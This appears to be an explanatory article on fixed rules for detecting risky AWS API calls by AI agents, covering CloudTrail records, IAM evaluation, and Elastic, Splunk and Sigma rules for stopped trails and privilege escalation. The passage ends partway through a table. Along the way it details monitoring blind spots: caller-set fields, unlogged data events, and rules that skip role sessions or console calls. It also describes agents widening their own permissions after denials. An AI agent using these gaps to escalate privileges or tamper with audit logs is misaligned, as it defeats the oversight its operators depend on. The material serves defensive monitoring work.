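# Fixed rules for flagging risky cloud API calls by AI agents

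## Cloud identities, API calls and the audit record

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out servers, storage and databases. Customers control these through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs send over the network. A single API call can start a server or delete a database. Companies now also let AI agents make these calls. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next step and carries it out with software tools. An agent that deploys code or repairs faults has some of the powers of a human administrator.

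Fixed rules are one way to monitor the use of those powers. People write a condition in advance, for instance "someone switched off the audit log", and a program checks whether each call, or each short sequence of calls, matches it. A rule can use only the information that the provider checks before carrying out a call or records about it. Most published rules and measurements concern AWS.

### Who makes a call

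AWS receives the same kind of request whether an administrator clicks "delete" in the web console, a scheduled script runs the command, or an agent decides to run it partway through a task. AWS's *How IAM works* lists the parts of a request: the action, the resource it concerns, the principal, data about the environment such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource. IAM (identity and access management) is the part of the platform that controls who may do what. Every change is an API call, with small exceptions. The audit log has separate event types for sign-ins and for a few console actions that are not API calls.

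The principal is the user, role or service in whose name the call reaches AWS. A user is a lasting identity, typically with a password or an access key. A role also has permissions, but a person, program or service takes it on ("assumes" it) only for a limited session, using temporary credentials that AWS issues. A program on a rented server often gets its permissions through a role that belongs to the server. AWS treats whoever holds valid credentials as the principal, so if a developer lends an agent her own credentials, the agent's calls look like hers.

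AWS permissions come from policies, which are documents that list the actions to allow or deny on particular resources. Each statement in a policy has an effect (Allow or Deny), a list of actions, a list of resources and sometimes a condition, such as "only from this network". Administrators attach policies to identities or resources.

### How AWS allows or denies a request

When a request arrives, AWS authenticates the principal and gathers what it knows about the request into a "request context". AWS lists about sixty general properties that a policy's condition can test there, from the age of the session credentials to the tags on a role. Then the policies come into play, in an order that AWS (2025) sets out for requests within one account:

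1. AWS searches all applicable policies for a Deny statement that fits the request. A single match ends the process, and AWS refuses.
2. Resource control policies must allow the action. An organisation with many AWS accounts uses them as a ceiling on what anyone may do to the resources in those accounts.
3. Service control policies must allow it as well. They are the matching ceiling on what the principals in those accounts may do.
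4. A policy on the resource itself, for example on a storage bucket, may grant access. For some kinds of principal an Allow at this point settles the request.
5. Otherwise a policy on the user or role must contain an Allow.
6. If the user or role has a permissions boundary, a ceiling on that one identity, the boundary must include the action.
7. If someone set a session policy when the session began, that policy must include the action too.

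AWS by default denies a request that no policy mentions, unless it comes from the account's root user (its original owner login). This is an implicit deny, as opposed to the explicit deny of step 1. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions as the union of what identity and resource policies allow, intersected with what boundaries and organisation-wide policies allow. An easily overlooked consequence is that removing a boundary can widen what a user may do, even though the call is a deletion and doesn't name any new permissions.

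An explicit deny wins because AWS checks for one first and stops when it finds it, so no Allow can override it. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) illustrates this with a user whose policy denies him access to every storage bucket with "log" in its name. He tries to save a file in such a bucket and fails. The example is a little weak, since no Allow statement covered that bucket and an implicit deny would have stopped him anyway. The explicit deny would matter if a colleague later gave him full access to all storage, because it would still block him when the implicit deny no longer applied.

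The difference between an explicit Deny and a missing Allow matters for agents because administrators often try to confine them with a narrow permissions boundary or session policy. Within one account, a resource policy that names a particular role session can grant an action even if the boundary or session policy omits it. Only an explicit Deny blocks the action. Adding permissions to the agent's role does not cancel a Deny. Someone would have to change the policy that contains it, which requires another API call with its own record.

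### One record, field by field

Suppose an agent running under a role called `ops-agent` gives a second role, `report-builder`, full access to the company's storage. CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, would record this in an entry like the one below, which is invented, shortened and modeled on the sample in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*.

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
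    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/ops-agent/ticket-4127",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-09-14T08:55:10Z" }
    }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T09:02:41Z",
  "eventSource": "iam.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "AttachRolePolicy",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.25",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.13.5 Python/3.11.4",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleName": "report-builder",
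    "policyArn": "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AmazonS3FullAccess"
  },
  "readOnly": false,
  "managementEvent": true
}
```

The event name identifies the action, and `eventSource` identifies the service that received the call. The caller chooses the action but cannot record it under a different name, because the entry reflects the call the service received.

`userIdentity` holds the caller's identity. The type `AssumedRole` means the call used temporary credentials from a role. The long string after `arn` (Amazon Resource Name, AWS's unique label for an identity or a resource) ends with the role and then the session name. AWS derives the role from the credentials, so the caller can't set it. But according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the session name is whatever value was in the request that opened the session, so "ticket-4127" may not refer to a real support ticket. An administrator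 can also require a "source identity", which names the original user. CloudTrail then logs it with later calls in the session, including those in which one role assumes another.

The source address field shows where the request came from. The caller does not write this value but can change it by sending the request through another machine. When an AWS service makes the call, the field holds only the service's domain name.

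The user agent describes the program that sent the request, here AWS's command-line tool. That program supplies the text and can put anything in it, so a rule that uses the user agent relies on the caller to report it accurately. None of the fields above proves by itself whether a person or a model chose the call.

The request parameters are often the most informative part. An `AttachRolePolicy` call could be routine, and only its parameters show which role received which policy. The caller chooses the parameters, but AWS also acts on them, so they accurately record what was requested. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail omits their content if it exceeds 100 KB in the standard format, so a defender sees the action without its details.

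This record has no `errorCode`, which normally means the call succeeded. The service adds the field when a request fails, for example because a policy denied it, and the caller cannot set it. Some services report errors in a different part of the record, so a missing code does not prove that the call succeeded.

The time is when the request was completed, in coordinated universal time, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. By then `ops-agent` had been at work for about seven minutes, counting from the session's creation date. The record typically reaches the customer's log some minutes later.

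One decision by an agent can leave several records. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes a call that asks CloudFormation, a service that builds infrastructure from a template, to create a set of resources. That call triggers further calls to other services, and the `invokedBy` field marks those that a service made. A record can also contain less information than the request AWS evaluated. The tags and condition properties that policies can test appear only in an enriched form of the log, which customers have to configure, and not in the logs that ordinary trails deliver. A policy can therefore depend on information that is unavailable to a rule reading the standard log.

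### Management events and data events

AWS classifies calls by what they act on. A management event records a call that changes or reads an account's configuration, such as attaching a policy, creating a network or setting up a log. A data event records a call that acts on what is stored or run inside a resource. AWS's *Logging data events* gives the examples of reading, writing or deleting a file in a storage bucket and running a function on Lambda, AWS's service for small programs.

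Every account has a record of management events from the start. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes it as an unalterable log of the past 90 days, kept separately for each of AWS's geographic regions. For anything longer the customer creates a trail, which delivers events to storage and can feed monitoring tools, or an event data store, which keeps them for searching. Both log management events by default and leave out data events, which often come in large volumes and cost extra. The event history never shows data events. (The default has at least one exception, as AWS notes for Lambda.)

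An account with default settings therefore records when an agent attaches a policy, but not when it reads ten thousand customer files. Much of the activity of AWS's own agent services also goes unrecorded, because AWS classes it as data events. These include activity on Bedrock agents and on the runtime, gateway and code interpreter of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents.

On Google Cloud, Admin Activity audit logs record configuration changes. Customers cannot disable these logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Data Access audit logs record access to data, and customers generally have to enable them. On Azure, the Activity Log records changes to resources, and the Microsoft Entra audit logs record changes to identities. Resource logs record operations inside a resource once a customer sets up collection.

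### Permissions and logs as special cases

Most harmful calls do their damage directly: a deleted database is gone. Two kinds of call matter more for what they make possible afterwards.

Some API calls give an identity more permissions. Security specialists call it privilege escalation when an identity gains permissions it was not meant to have. *TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models an account as a graph to show how permissions spread. The model starts with the permissions assigned to each user, role or service, adds those of everything linked to it, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Some permissions also let their holder create new links, and the calculation then starts again. The paper's running example is based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In the paper's version, the role of a compromised server cannot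 access the stored files, but it has permission to assume a second role that can read them.

CloudTrail classes the move between the two roles as a management event and the reading of the files as a data event. An account with default settings would record the role change but not the theft, which is a good reason to monitor calls that widen access. Monitoring them also matters for agents with no bad intent. An agent that gets an "access denied" error during an ordinary task might try to fix it by granting a broader policy, and its mistakes could then do more damage than its owners assumed.

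The other kind of call, known as audit tampering, stops, deletes or narrows the logs and monitors that record what happens in an account. Changing a trail does not affect the 90-day event history, so a call that stops a trail remains visible there. But the account loses the long-term copy, any data events that the trail collected, and the feed to the rules and tools that read from it. Customers also narrow their logs for ordinary reasons, such as cost. AWS's *Logging management events* explains how to exclude calls to its encryption-key service, since logging them can run up a large bill.

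### False positives, precision and recall

Since the same call can be an attack or routine maintenance, a rule will sometimes be wrong. An alert on a harmless call is a false positive. Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful calls, and recall is the share of harmful calls that raise an alert. Take 100 calls, five of them harmful, and a rule that raises ten alerts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
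|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No alert | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The rule has a precision of 40% (4 of 10 alerts) and a recall of 80% (4 of 5 harmful calls). The six false positives are 60% of the alerts but only about 6% of the 95 harmless calls, and a vendor could quote either figure as a "false positive rate". A rule that flagged all 100 calls would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%, so neither measure means much without the other. In real accounts, far fewer than one call in twenty is harmful, which lowers precision. People also have to judge which calls in such a table are harmful, because no field in the audit record marks them.

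## How a fixed rule turns a log record into an alert

A fixed rule is a function that takes a log record and returns yes or no. In its simplest form it has a set of tests, all of which the record must pass, and sometimes a set of exceptions, none of which may apply:

```
alert(record) = test 1 and test 2 and ... and test n
                and not (exception 1 or ... or exception m)
```

A test compares one field with a value, a list of values or a text pattern chosen by the rule's author. An exception has the same form, for example "the caller is the maintenance role". If any test fails, the rule raises no alert, however odd the rest of the record looks. Adding a test or exception can therefore only reduce the number of alerts, while adding accepted values to a test's list can only increase it. The same record always gets the same result, so anyone who doubts an alert can go through the tests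 by hand.

Defenders often share such rules in Sigma, a format not tied to any one log product. Swan's *What Are SIGMA Rules* describes the core of a Sigma rule as a log source, selections of field values and a Boolean condition that joins them. A translator then converts the rule into the query language of the product that holds the logs.

### The rule for a stopped trail

Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended* (2020) is a typical single-record rule. Elastic sells software for storing and searching logs, and it supplies this rule to its customers. The rule raises an alert when someone stops a CloudTrail trail, and it has four tests:

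| Test | Field | Required value | What the test excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | `data_stream.dataset` | `aws.cloudtrail` | Records from other systems in the same store |
| Service | `event.provider` | `cloudtrail.amazonaws.com` | Calls to all other AWS services |
| Action | `event.action` | `StopLogging` | Other CloudTrail calls, including those that change or delete a trail |
| Outcome | `event.outcome` | `success` | Attempts that AWS refused or that failed for another reason |

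The `AttachRolePolicy` record in the previous section would pass the data source and outcome tests and fail the other two. The service test is needed even with such a specific action name, because AWS defines action names separately for each service and another service could use the same one.

The outcome test is the most debatable. Suppose `ops-agent` tries to stop a trail to save money and an explicit Deny blocks the call. Logging continues and Elastic's rule raises no alert. That makes sense if the only worry is a gap in the log, but the attempt would still be worth knowing about, since it suggests that something is wrong with the agent's instructions or that someone else has its credentials. *AWS CloudTrail Important Change*, a Sigma rule by vitaliy0x1 (2020), has no outcome test, so it also matches failed attempts to stop, update or delete a trail. Another solution is to use two rules.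 The rule index detection.fyi lists two from Elastic for enabling AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for such models, with one covering successful calls and the other covering calls that AWS denied.

AWS's record has no outcome field. Software between CloudTrail and the rule has to work out from the error details whether a call succeeded, and any mistake it makes can make the rule's result wrong too. Splunk's *AWS Defense Evasion Stop Logging Cloudtrail*, a competitor's rule for the same call, requires `errorCode` to equal "success". The raw record of a successful call doesn't normally contain an `errorCode`, so the rule presumably relies on Splunk's AWS add-on to fill in the value. Customers have to install that add-on first.

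Splunk's rule also excludes calls whose user agent is the AWS web console, so an administrator would raise an alert by stopping a trail from the command line but not from the console. This may reduce noise, but it makes the rule depend on text that the calling program supplies.

Elastic's four tests do not check the caller, the network address or which trail is involved. Elastic leaves those to the person who reads the alert, and advises them to identify the caller, check whether the trail covered several regions or a whole organisation, and search for sensitive calls around the same time. It also warns that the caller may be an administrator with a good reason, and suggests exempting known behaviour, which means adding an exception to the formula above. If the exception names a role that an agent can also use, it covers the agent too.

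Single-record rules can be more specific than this one. An Elastic rule on detection.fyi for Bedrock AgentCore matches the successful creation of a browser or code interpreter for an agent, but only if the tool has both a role and access to the public internet. Either property alone might be unremarkable, but the combination lets code an agent writes reach the internet and call other AWS services.

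The query language also limits what a rule can check. EQL (Event Query Language), which Elastic uses for some of its rules, cannot compare two fields of the same record, according to Elastic's *EQL syntax reference*. A rule author can write "the caller is `ops-agent`" but not "the caller is the same as the user whose permissions changed". The second condition requires a different query language or a field that the software computes in advance.

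### Rules that look at more than one record

The StopLogging rule can test each record on its own. Many suspicious patterns appear only across several records, so a rule that detects them takes both the new record and a defined stretch of earlier log as input. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* recommends different rule types for counts, ordered events and values that have never appeared before.

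**Counts.** A threshold rule alerts when the number of matching records reaches a limit. A rule for an agent that keeps running into refusals could look like this:

```
for each principal, over the last 6 minutes:
    n = number of calls that AWS denied
    alert if n >= 20
```

A program that checks records as they arrive would need one counter per principal, plus the times of recent matches so that it can drop old ones. Some rules count distinct values instead, which requires a list of the values already seen. An example in Elastic's *Threshold rules* requires a network address to make at least 50 connections to at least 25 different ports, so that 50 connections to the same port do not count as a scan. Elastic's cloud rules use the same idea. One on detection.fyi matches when three or more principals ask AWS for their own identity from one address within ten minutes, which may mean that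 someone is trying out stolen credentials.

Elastic's software checks a threshold rule by searching the stored log afresh at each run, rather than keeping a running count. It can therefore miss a burst that spans two runs, even when the total exceeds the threshold. Elastic gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes, looks back six, and alerts at 100 failed logins from one address. If 120 failures occur at a steady rate over three minutes, beginning two minutes before a run, that run counts 80. The next run looks back far enough to count only the last 80, so neither reaches 100. A longer look-back would catch this burst, but it would also let slower, more ordinary activity reach the limit.

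**Sequences.** A sequence rule requires events in a particular order, usually from the same principal and within a time window. Elastic has one for Bedrock, listed on detection.fyi, that works roughly as follows:

```
same principal, using a long-term access key, within 15 minutes:
    step 1: a call that lists the available AI models
    step 2: a call that runs a model
    alert when step 2 follows step 1
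```

Each step is harmless by itself. Elastic combines them because most legitimate Bedrock programs use roles with temporary credentials, so a long-term key that is used first to see what is available and then to run a model may be stolen.

A step can also be the absence of an event, which Elastic allows if the rule has a time window. For example, a StopLogging rule could alert only if nobody restarts the trail within 15 minutes. It would ignore short maintenance stops, but it could not alert until the 15 minutes were over, which is a long time for a trail to be off.

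Sequence rules need little memory because they do not look for every possible combination of events. EQL's *Implementation Details* gives an example with two users and a three-step rule for the commands `whoami`, `hostname` and `ifconfig`. When a user runs the first command, the program stores a pending match. The second command moves that match to the next stage, and the third completes it. Each user can have only one pending match at each stage, so if the user repeats the first command, the newer event replaces the older one. For *k* steps and *m* principals, the program stores at most (*k* − 1) × *m* pending matches, however many records arrive.

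The program's report leaves out some detail. In the example, eight different combinations of the commands run by the user `root` have the right order, but the program reports only one, which begins with the second `whoami` rather than the first. An investigator who takes the start of the reported sequence as the start of the incident could therefore pick too late a time.

**First appearances.** A first-seen rule, which Elastic calls a "new terms" rule, alerts when a value or combination of values occurs that is absent from a set period of history. Elastic has one for changes to a role's trust policy, the document that says who may assume the role. With an illustrative window of 14 days, it amounts to this:

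```
for each change to a role's trust policy:
    key = (account, caller, role that the call changed)
    alert if key does not occur in the previous 14 days
```

Suppose `ops-agent` changes the trust policy of the `report-builder` role for the first time on Monday. The rule triggers an alert. If the agent changes the policy again on Tuesday, the rule does not trigger another, even if nobody has looked at Monday's alert. If the agent then leaves the role alone for three weeks, its next change counts as new and triggers an alert again.

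This type needs the most memory because the software must keep either every combination that occurred in the window or a stored log it can search for them. Elastic's *New terms rules* uses windows of 14 and 30 days in its examples and warns that too short a window produces many false positives, because rare but normal values keep appearing as new. Longer windows take more computing power. In a draft of the same guide, Elastic recommends 30 to 90 days for finding truly rare events and notes that such rules run more slowly.

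The choice of fields matters at least as much as the window. The long identity string in the example record ended in the session name "ticket-4127". A rule that used the whole string would treat `ops-agent` as new with every ticket, so a busy agent could trigger it all day. Using only the role avoids this, but then the rule cannot detect when an unfamiliar person or program starts using a familiar role.

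A first-seen rule is fixed, although two companies with the same rule can get different results for the same call because their histories supply different lists of known values. People choose the fields, the window and the condition "not on the list" in advance, and none of these change as records come in. A caller who appeared once in the window counts as just as familiar as one who appears every hour. Anyone with the same log can repeat the search and get the same answer. Elastic separates these rules from its machine-learning rules, in which software builds a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it.

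Products differ in which types of rule they support. Graylog's *Sigma Rules* says its log software handles three kinds of multi-record Sigma rule: counts of events, counts of distinct values and ordered sequences. The list does not include first appearances, so a team that moves its rules between products may have to rebuild some by hand.

### Severity and risk scores

An alert usually comes with a severity and often with a number. These help people decide which alert to look at first, but they don't affect whether the rule matches.

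Elastic's *Common rule settings* defines four severity levels, each with its own range of risk scores on a scale from 0 to 100. "Low" alerts (0–21) are of interest but usually not security incidents, "medium" alerts (22–47) require investigation, "high" alerts (48–73) require immediate investigation, and "critical" alerts (74–100) mean that an incident is highly likely. When a rule's author picks a severity, the software fills in a default score, which the author can adjust.

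The StopLogging rule shows how much judgement goes into setting a rule's severity. Elastic rates the rule as medium severity, with a score of 47, in its documentation for version 8.19, but as high severity, with a score of 73, on its current page. Each score is the top of its band, so Elastic probably made a single decision to move the rule up one level. The change seems recent, because the score was still 47 in a version dated April 2026. The rule's four tests are the same as in version 8.2, apart from a renamed field.

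Other vendors rate the same event differently. Splunk assigns a risk score of 90 out of 100, while the Sigma rule by vitaliy0x1 is marked medium. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS CloudTrail has been stopped* is "informational" by default and low or medium for some variants. Some of the spread may come from differences in the detectors, since Palo Alto's has a 30-day training period and the others have none. Still, such a wide spread would be hard to explain if the ratings were measurements.

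In the Elastic forum thread *How do elastic Apply Severity to pre-built rules?*, Oliver2 asked whether the severity of Elastic's pre-built rules was a random number or came from a documented framework. Garrett, apparently replying for Elastic, could not find a fixed mapping from attack techniques to scores. He described the ratings as a mix of the rule author's interpretation, categorisation and expertise.

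A score of 73 therefore does not mean that 73% of the alerts concern harmful calls. The score is also the same whoever made the call, unless the customer sets up an override based on fields in the record. A company that lets agents manage its logging might reasonably give a stopped trail a higher score than would a company where two administrators manage logging by hand.

### Testing a rule

When a rule produces no alerts, it may be broken, or there may be nothing to report. StopLogging calls are rare, so a broken version of Elastic's rule could go unnoticed for years.

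The easiest way to test a rule is to replay old records. Splunk's rule comes with a recorded dataset, and Splunk lists the results of a unit test and an integration test on it. Customers can replay the same data in their own installation. Elastic's software can preview a rule before the author saves it, as Elastic's *Create a detection rule* explains. Running a new rule over a month of a company's own logs shows roughly how many alerts to expect. It is a poor test of whether the rule would catch the risky call it targets, because the month may not contain one. A good test set for the StopLogging rule would have one record that should match and four others that each fail only one of the rule's conditions, such as a record of a denied attempt.

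Replay starts from an existing record. To test the whole path, from the API call through CloudTrail and the log software to the alert, a team can use an attack emulation tool to stage the event in an account that holds nothing of value. Datadog Security Labs' *Stopping a CloudTrail trail* recommends Stratus Red Team, a self-contained program that stages this and other cloud attacks. A community index, frack113's *Find sigma rule*, matches Sigma rules with tests from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack simulations. Its AWS tests include one for narrowing a trail, which runs through Stratus. The test account has to feed the same log software as the real accounts, or the result does not apply to them.

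Staging the event also guards against errors in the documentation, because the log record shows the actual event name. Vectra AI's *Stop CloudTrail Trail* describes a similar test, which restarts the trail afterwards. It gives the resulting event name as `StopTrail` and later names `DeleteTrail` as the event to look for. The rules from Elastic, Splunk and vitaliy0x1 all match `StopLogging`. A rule based on Vectra's description would be a valid query but would probably never match a stopped trail.

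A rule that has passed a test can still break later, because the format of the records can change. Each CloudTrail record carries a version number, currently 1.11. AWS raises the number after the point when it adds fields, which existing rules can ignore. It raises the number before the point when it removes a field or changes how a value is written, which can break existing rules. AWS recommends that a program check that the first number is exactly the one it expects and that the second is at least as high as it needs.

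That check does not cover changes in the log software. In Elastic's rule, the field for the data source used to be `event.dataset` and is now `data_stream.dataset`. If a customer's records had only one of these fields and the rule tested the other, the record of every stopped trail would fail the rule's first test. Whether anyone would notice depends partly on the query language. According to Elastic, an EQL query that names a non-existent field returns an error by default. If the field is marked as optional, the query treats it as empty, and a test for a particular value fails without an error.

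Some teams now rerun their tests automatically. The security company SCYTHE has published 140 Sigma rules with a system that validates them at every change and tests them with Atomic Red Team. It argues that most rules are written once and never tested again, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells attack simulations. Its rules cover Windows, Linux and Microsoft's cloud but not AWS. A team could test a CloudTrail rule the same way, by staging a call after every update to the rule or the log software. It should also run the test on a schedule, because AWS can change the records without any update on the customer's side.

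## Rules for calls that widen an identity's permissions

Unlike the StopLogging rule in the previous section, a rule for privilege escalation can't rely on a single action name. Dozens of calls can give an identity more permissions, and most of them are also used in ordinary administration.

### From a list of attacks to a set of searches

Many published rules on escalation go back to a list of attacks. In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of the penetration testing company Rhino Security Labs described 21 methods by which someone with a weak AWS identity could gain more permissions, in the worst case full control of the account. Thirteen change IAM itself, for example by attaching a policy or creating an access key for another user. The other eight go through services that run code or build infrastructure, such as Lambda and CloudFormation. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* credits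 earlier research by Asaf Hecht and his colleagues at the security company CyberArk into "shadow admins", identities that are not formally administrators but could acquire the same powers.

Rhino's list covers permissions, but a rule can match only the calls in a log. It can't detect someone who has permission to attach policies but never uses it. To write rules from the list, a defender first has to find out which CloudTrail records each method produces. Splunk's *Detecting AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* describes how its research team did this by simulating attacks with Atomic Red Team and collecting the resulting records, then wrote searches that match them.

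Patel credits Rhino's work as the inspiration for the collection of searches in *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* (2021). One version has 13 searches, three of which repeat others for a second log format. Five of the remaining ten appear, from their names, to match methods on Rhino's list: creating a new version of a policy, changing a policy's default version, creating an access key, creating a console password and changing a console password. The other five cover related events, such as deleted groups. That version has no search for attaching a policy to a user, which is about the most direct method there is, or for the eight methods that go through other services.

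Even a search that covers a method may cover only part of it. An AWS policy can have several versions, but only the default version is in force. Patel's search in *AWS Create Policy Version to allow all resources* matches a new version if one of its statements has `*` (every action) as its action. It would miss a version that allows every IAM action and nothing else, although the holder of such a policy could use it to grant all other permissions. The search doesn't test whether the new version became the default, or whether the statement allows or denies, so a version that denies everything would also raise an alert.

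### Five ways to gain permissions

A longer list would fill some of these gaps, and it helps to know what kinds of call belong on it. Hu and Khurshid, whose graph model TAC appeared in the first section, reviewed the documentation of more than 14,000 AWS operations and sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five categories: permission request, permission delegation, permission inheritance, code execution and credential takeover.

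In a **permission request**, the caller asks IAM to grant permissions to an identity. `AttachUserPolicy` attaches an existing policy to a user, while `PutUserPolicy` writes a policy directly into the user's settings (an "inline" policy). The important fields are the user's name and the policy's identifier or text. An administrator setting up a new colleague's account makes the same calls with similar values. Policy changes are even more common where software manages the infrastructure. Elastic's *AWS IAM Customer Managed Policy Version Created or Default Version Set* warns that deployment pipelines routinely publish new policy versions.

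**Permission delegation** means that the caller has a service make the change. Hu and Khurshid's example is `UpdateStack`, which has CloudFormation update a set of resources. The update might give a Lambda function a different role and therefore different permissions. A defender would check the template and any role the caller chose for CloudFormation to use. Every routine update leaves the same kind of record, and the change of role may be visible only in the records of the calls CloudFormation makes afterwards. If CloudFormation works under a role of its own, those later records show that role as the principal, so a rule has to connect them to the `UpdateStack` call to identify the original caller.

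A principal can also gain permissions through **permission inheritance**, by joining something that already has them. `AddUserToGroup` gives a user all the permissions of a group. Its request contains the names of the user and the group, but not the group's permissions, so adding `maria` to `team-7` could change little or could make her an administrator. People often change teams, and an ordinary transfer produces the same kind of record as one that makes someone an administrator.

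In **code execution**, the caller changes a program that runs with someone else's permissions. `UpdateFunctionCode` replaces the code of a Lambda function, and the new code runs with the permissions of the function's role. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), this call leads to escalation only if the function has a role, the role has permissions that the caller lacks, and something runs the function after the change. The request identifies the function but not the role, and none of these conditions can be checked from the call alone. Developers also use this call to release new versions of their software, perhaps several times a day, so an alert on every call would be of little use. Ignoring the call is risky too. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 intrusion through a Lambda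 function.

The last category, **credential takeover**, covers calls that create or reset another identity's credentials. `CreateAccessKey` creates a key for a user, and `UpdateLoginProfile` changes a user's console password. Both are harmless when people make these changes for themselves, so the rule should check whether the caller and the target are different. This check will also flag an administrator who replaces a colleague's lost key or forgotten password.

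Published rules compare caller and target in different ways and make different mistakes. The Sigma rule *AWS IAM Backdoor Users Keys* (faloker, 2020) exempts a call if the caller's identity string contains the target's name. If `joanna` creates a key for `ann`, the rule treats them as the same person because `joanna` contains `ann`. According to the rule's notes, the filter cannot cover every way of naming users.

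The search on Splunk's *Detection* page for `CreateAccessKey` uses an exact comparison instead, but it only matches callers of the type `IAMUser`, which leaves out every role session. An agent that runs under a role, like `ops-agent` in the earlier examples, could create keys for any number of users without matching the search. The restriction makes sense for comparing one user name with another, but it is less suitable for accounts in which agents do much of the administration.

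A 2022 version of Patel's `UpdateLoginProfile` search for password changes leaves out calls whose user agent is the web console, where many administrators would reset a password. For new passwords, Splunk searches for the creation of a password combined with a console sign-in from the same network address. This search matches when an administrator creates a password for a colleague who signs in from behind the same office address, but not when the colleague signs in from home, because the addresses differ.

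### Why role passing has to be inferred

Six of Rhino's 21 methods depend on role passing. A service such as Lambda needs a role to act in a customer's account, so whoever creates a function has to choose one. AWS describes a hypothetical user in its IAM guide, Alice, who is not allowed to use the storage service. If she could pass a role with storage permissions to another service, that service could work with the stored files on her behalf.

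To prevent this, AWS requires anyone creating a function to have `lambda:CreateFunction` and also `iam:PassRole` for the role in the request, according to advancedweb.hu's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM*. A rule that matches events called `PassRole` would never raise an alert, because AWS states that PassRole is a permission, not an API call, and that CloudTrail generates no log entry for it. AWS tells defenders to look at the record of the call that created or changed the resource. For a Lambda function, the `CreateFunction` record shows which role the function received.

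A rule for role passing thus looks something like this:

```
the call is CreateFunction
and it succeeded
and the role in the request is on a list of powerful roles
```

The third line is the difficult one because the record contains the role's name but not its permissions. People therefore have to keep a list of powerful roles and update it whenever someone creates or changes a role. Without the list, the rule would flag most new functions. AWS describes a developer who passes a role in a `CreateFunction` call as a typical example, and says that programs usually run with different permissions from those of the developer who creates them. It is therefore quite normal for a function to have permissions that its creator lacks.

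The rule also needs a version for each service. For example, a rented server on EC2 gets its role through an "instance profile", so the rule has to include a lookup of the role in that profile. AWS's reference table of permissions can help find the relevant calls, since it lists `iam:PassRole` as a dependent action of `CreateFunction`. Requests to some services may not contain a role. EC2 Auto Scaling (which adds and removes servers as demand changes) uses a default role if the caller doesn't specify one, and in that case AWS does not require `iam:PassRole`.

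For most services, the caller passes the role once, during setup, and the service then assumes it whenever necessary. A rule that misses the setup call will not catch the service's later use of the role. Administrators can also restrict which roles a principal may pass, which leaves fewer roles for the rule to check.

Finally, a caller can gain a role's permissions without passing the role, by changing a resource that already has it. Datadog Security Labs puts these changes, such as a call to `UpdateFunctionCode`, in a separate category. They don't require `iam:PassRole`, and the request doesn't include the role, so a defender who monitors only newly passed roles would miss them.

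### One rule in three stages

Policy attachments are easier to monitor, because the record shows both the policy and the identity that receives it. They are a good example of how a rule changes as its author narrows it:

```
stage 1:  the call is AttachUserPolicy, AttachGroupPolicy or AttachRolePolicy
          and it succeeded
stage 2:  stage 1, and the policy's name is AdministratorAccess
stage 3:  stage 2, and the user or role that receives the policy is the caller
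```

The first stage catches every successful attachment, so the rule's author doesn't need to know in advance which policies are dangerous. But the rule also raises an alert for each new colleague and each new service. Soto's Splunk search, *aws detect attach to role policy*, looks for policy attachments in general. Splunk marks it as experimental and intends it for manual investigation. Soto warns in its notes that attachments "can create a lot of noise" and suggests narrowing the search to particular values, such as failed calls. Filtering for failed calls would keep the attempts that AWS refused and drop the attachments that took effect, which is the opposite of what stage 1 does.

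The second stage adds a test for `AdministratorAccess`, an AWS-supplied policy that allows everything. Elastic's *AWS IAM AdministratorAccess Policy Attached to User* uses the same test for users, and similar Elastic rules cover roles and groups. The added test should produce far fewer alerts, each for a large increase in permissions. For groups, the record may not show the size of the increase, because all members inherit the access, as described in Elastic's *AWS IAM AdministratorAccess Policy Attached to Group*, but the request contains only the group's name.

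A rule can match either the policy's name or its full identifier. Identifiers in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud begin with `arn:aws-eusc` instead of `arn:aws`, so a rule copied from an ordinary account could fail there if it matches the full identifier.

The second stage misses more than it may seem to. In the sample record from the first section, `ops-agent` gave `report-builder` full access to the company's storage through the `AmazonS3FullAccess` policy, so the record would match stage 1 but not stage 2. A company can also write its own policy with the same content as `AdministratorAccess` and give it any name. Or someone could publish a much broader version of a harmless policy that is already attached, which would leave no new attachment to match.

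Elastic uses a first-seen rule to try to cover policies that companies write themselves. *AWS IAM Customer-Managed Policy Attached to Role by Rare User* alerts when a caller attaches such a policy to a role and the combination of caller and role is new. The rule doesn't require a list of dangerous policies, but it would also flag an administrator's first legitimate change to a role.

The third stage checks whether the call widens the caller's own permissions. For a user, the rule compares the caller's name with the name in the request. For an agent under a role, the caller's identity string also includes the session name, so it doesn't match the role's own identifier. The rule should use `sessionContext.sessionIssuer`, which identifies the role. For a group, the rule needs a list of members, which is not in the record. Elastic leaves this comparison to the person who reads the alert, and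 advises them to identify the caller and the user who received the policy.

With this test, the rule no longer flags an administrator who gives access to somebody else, which is probably the most common harmless case. What remains is close to the meaning of privilege escalation. The following invented calls show what each stage would do:

| Call by `ops-agent` | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
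| Attaches a read-only policy to the user `maria` | Alert | None | None |
| Attaches `AdministratorAccess` to `maria`, a new administrator | Alert | Alert | None |
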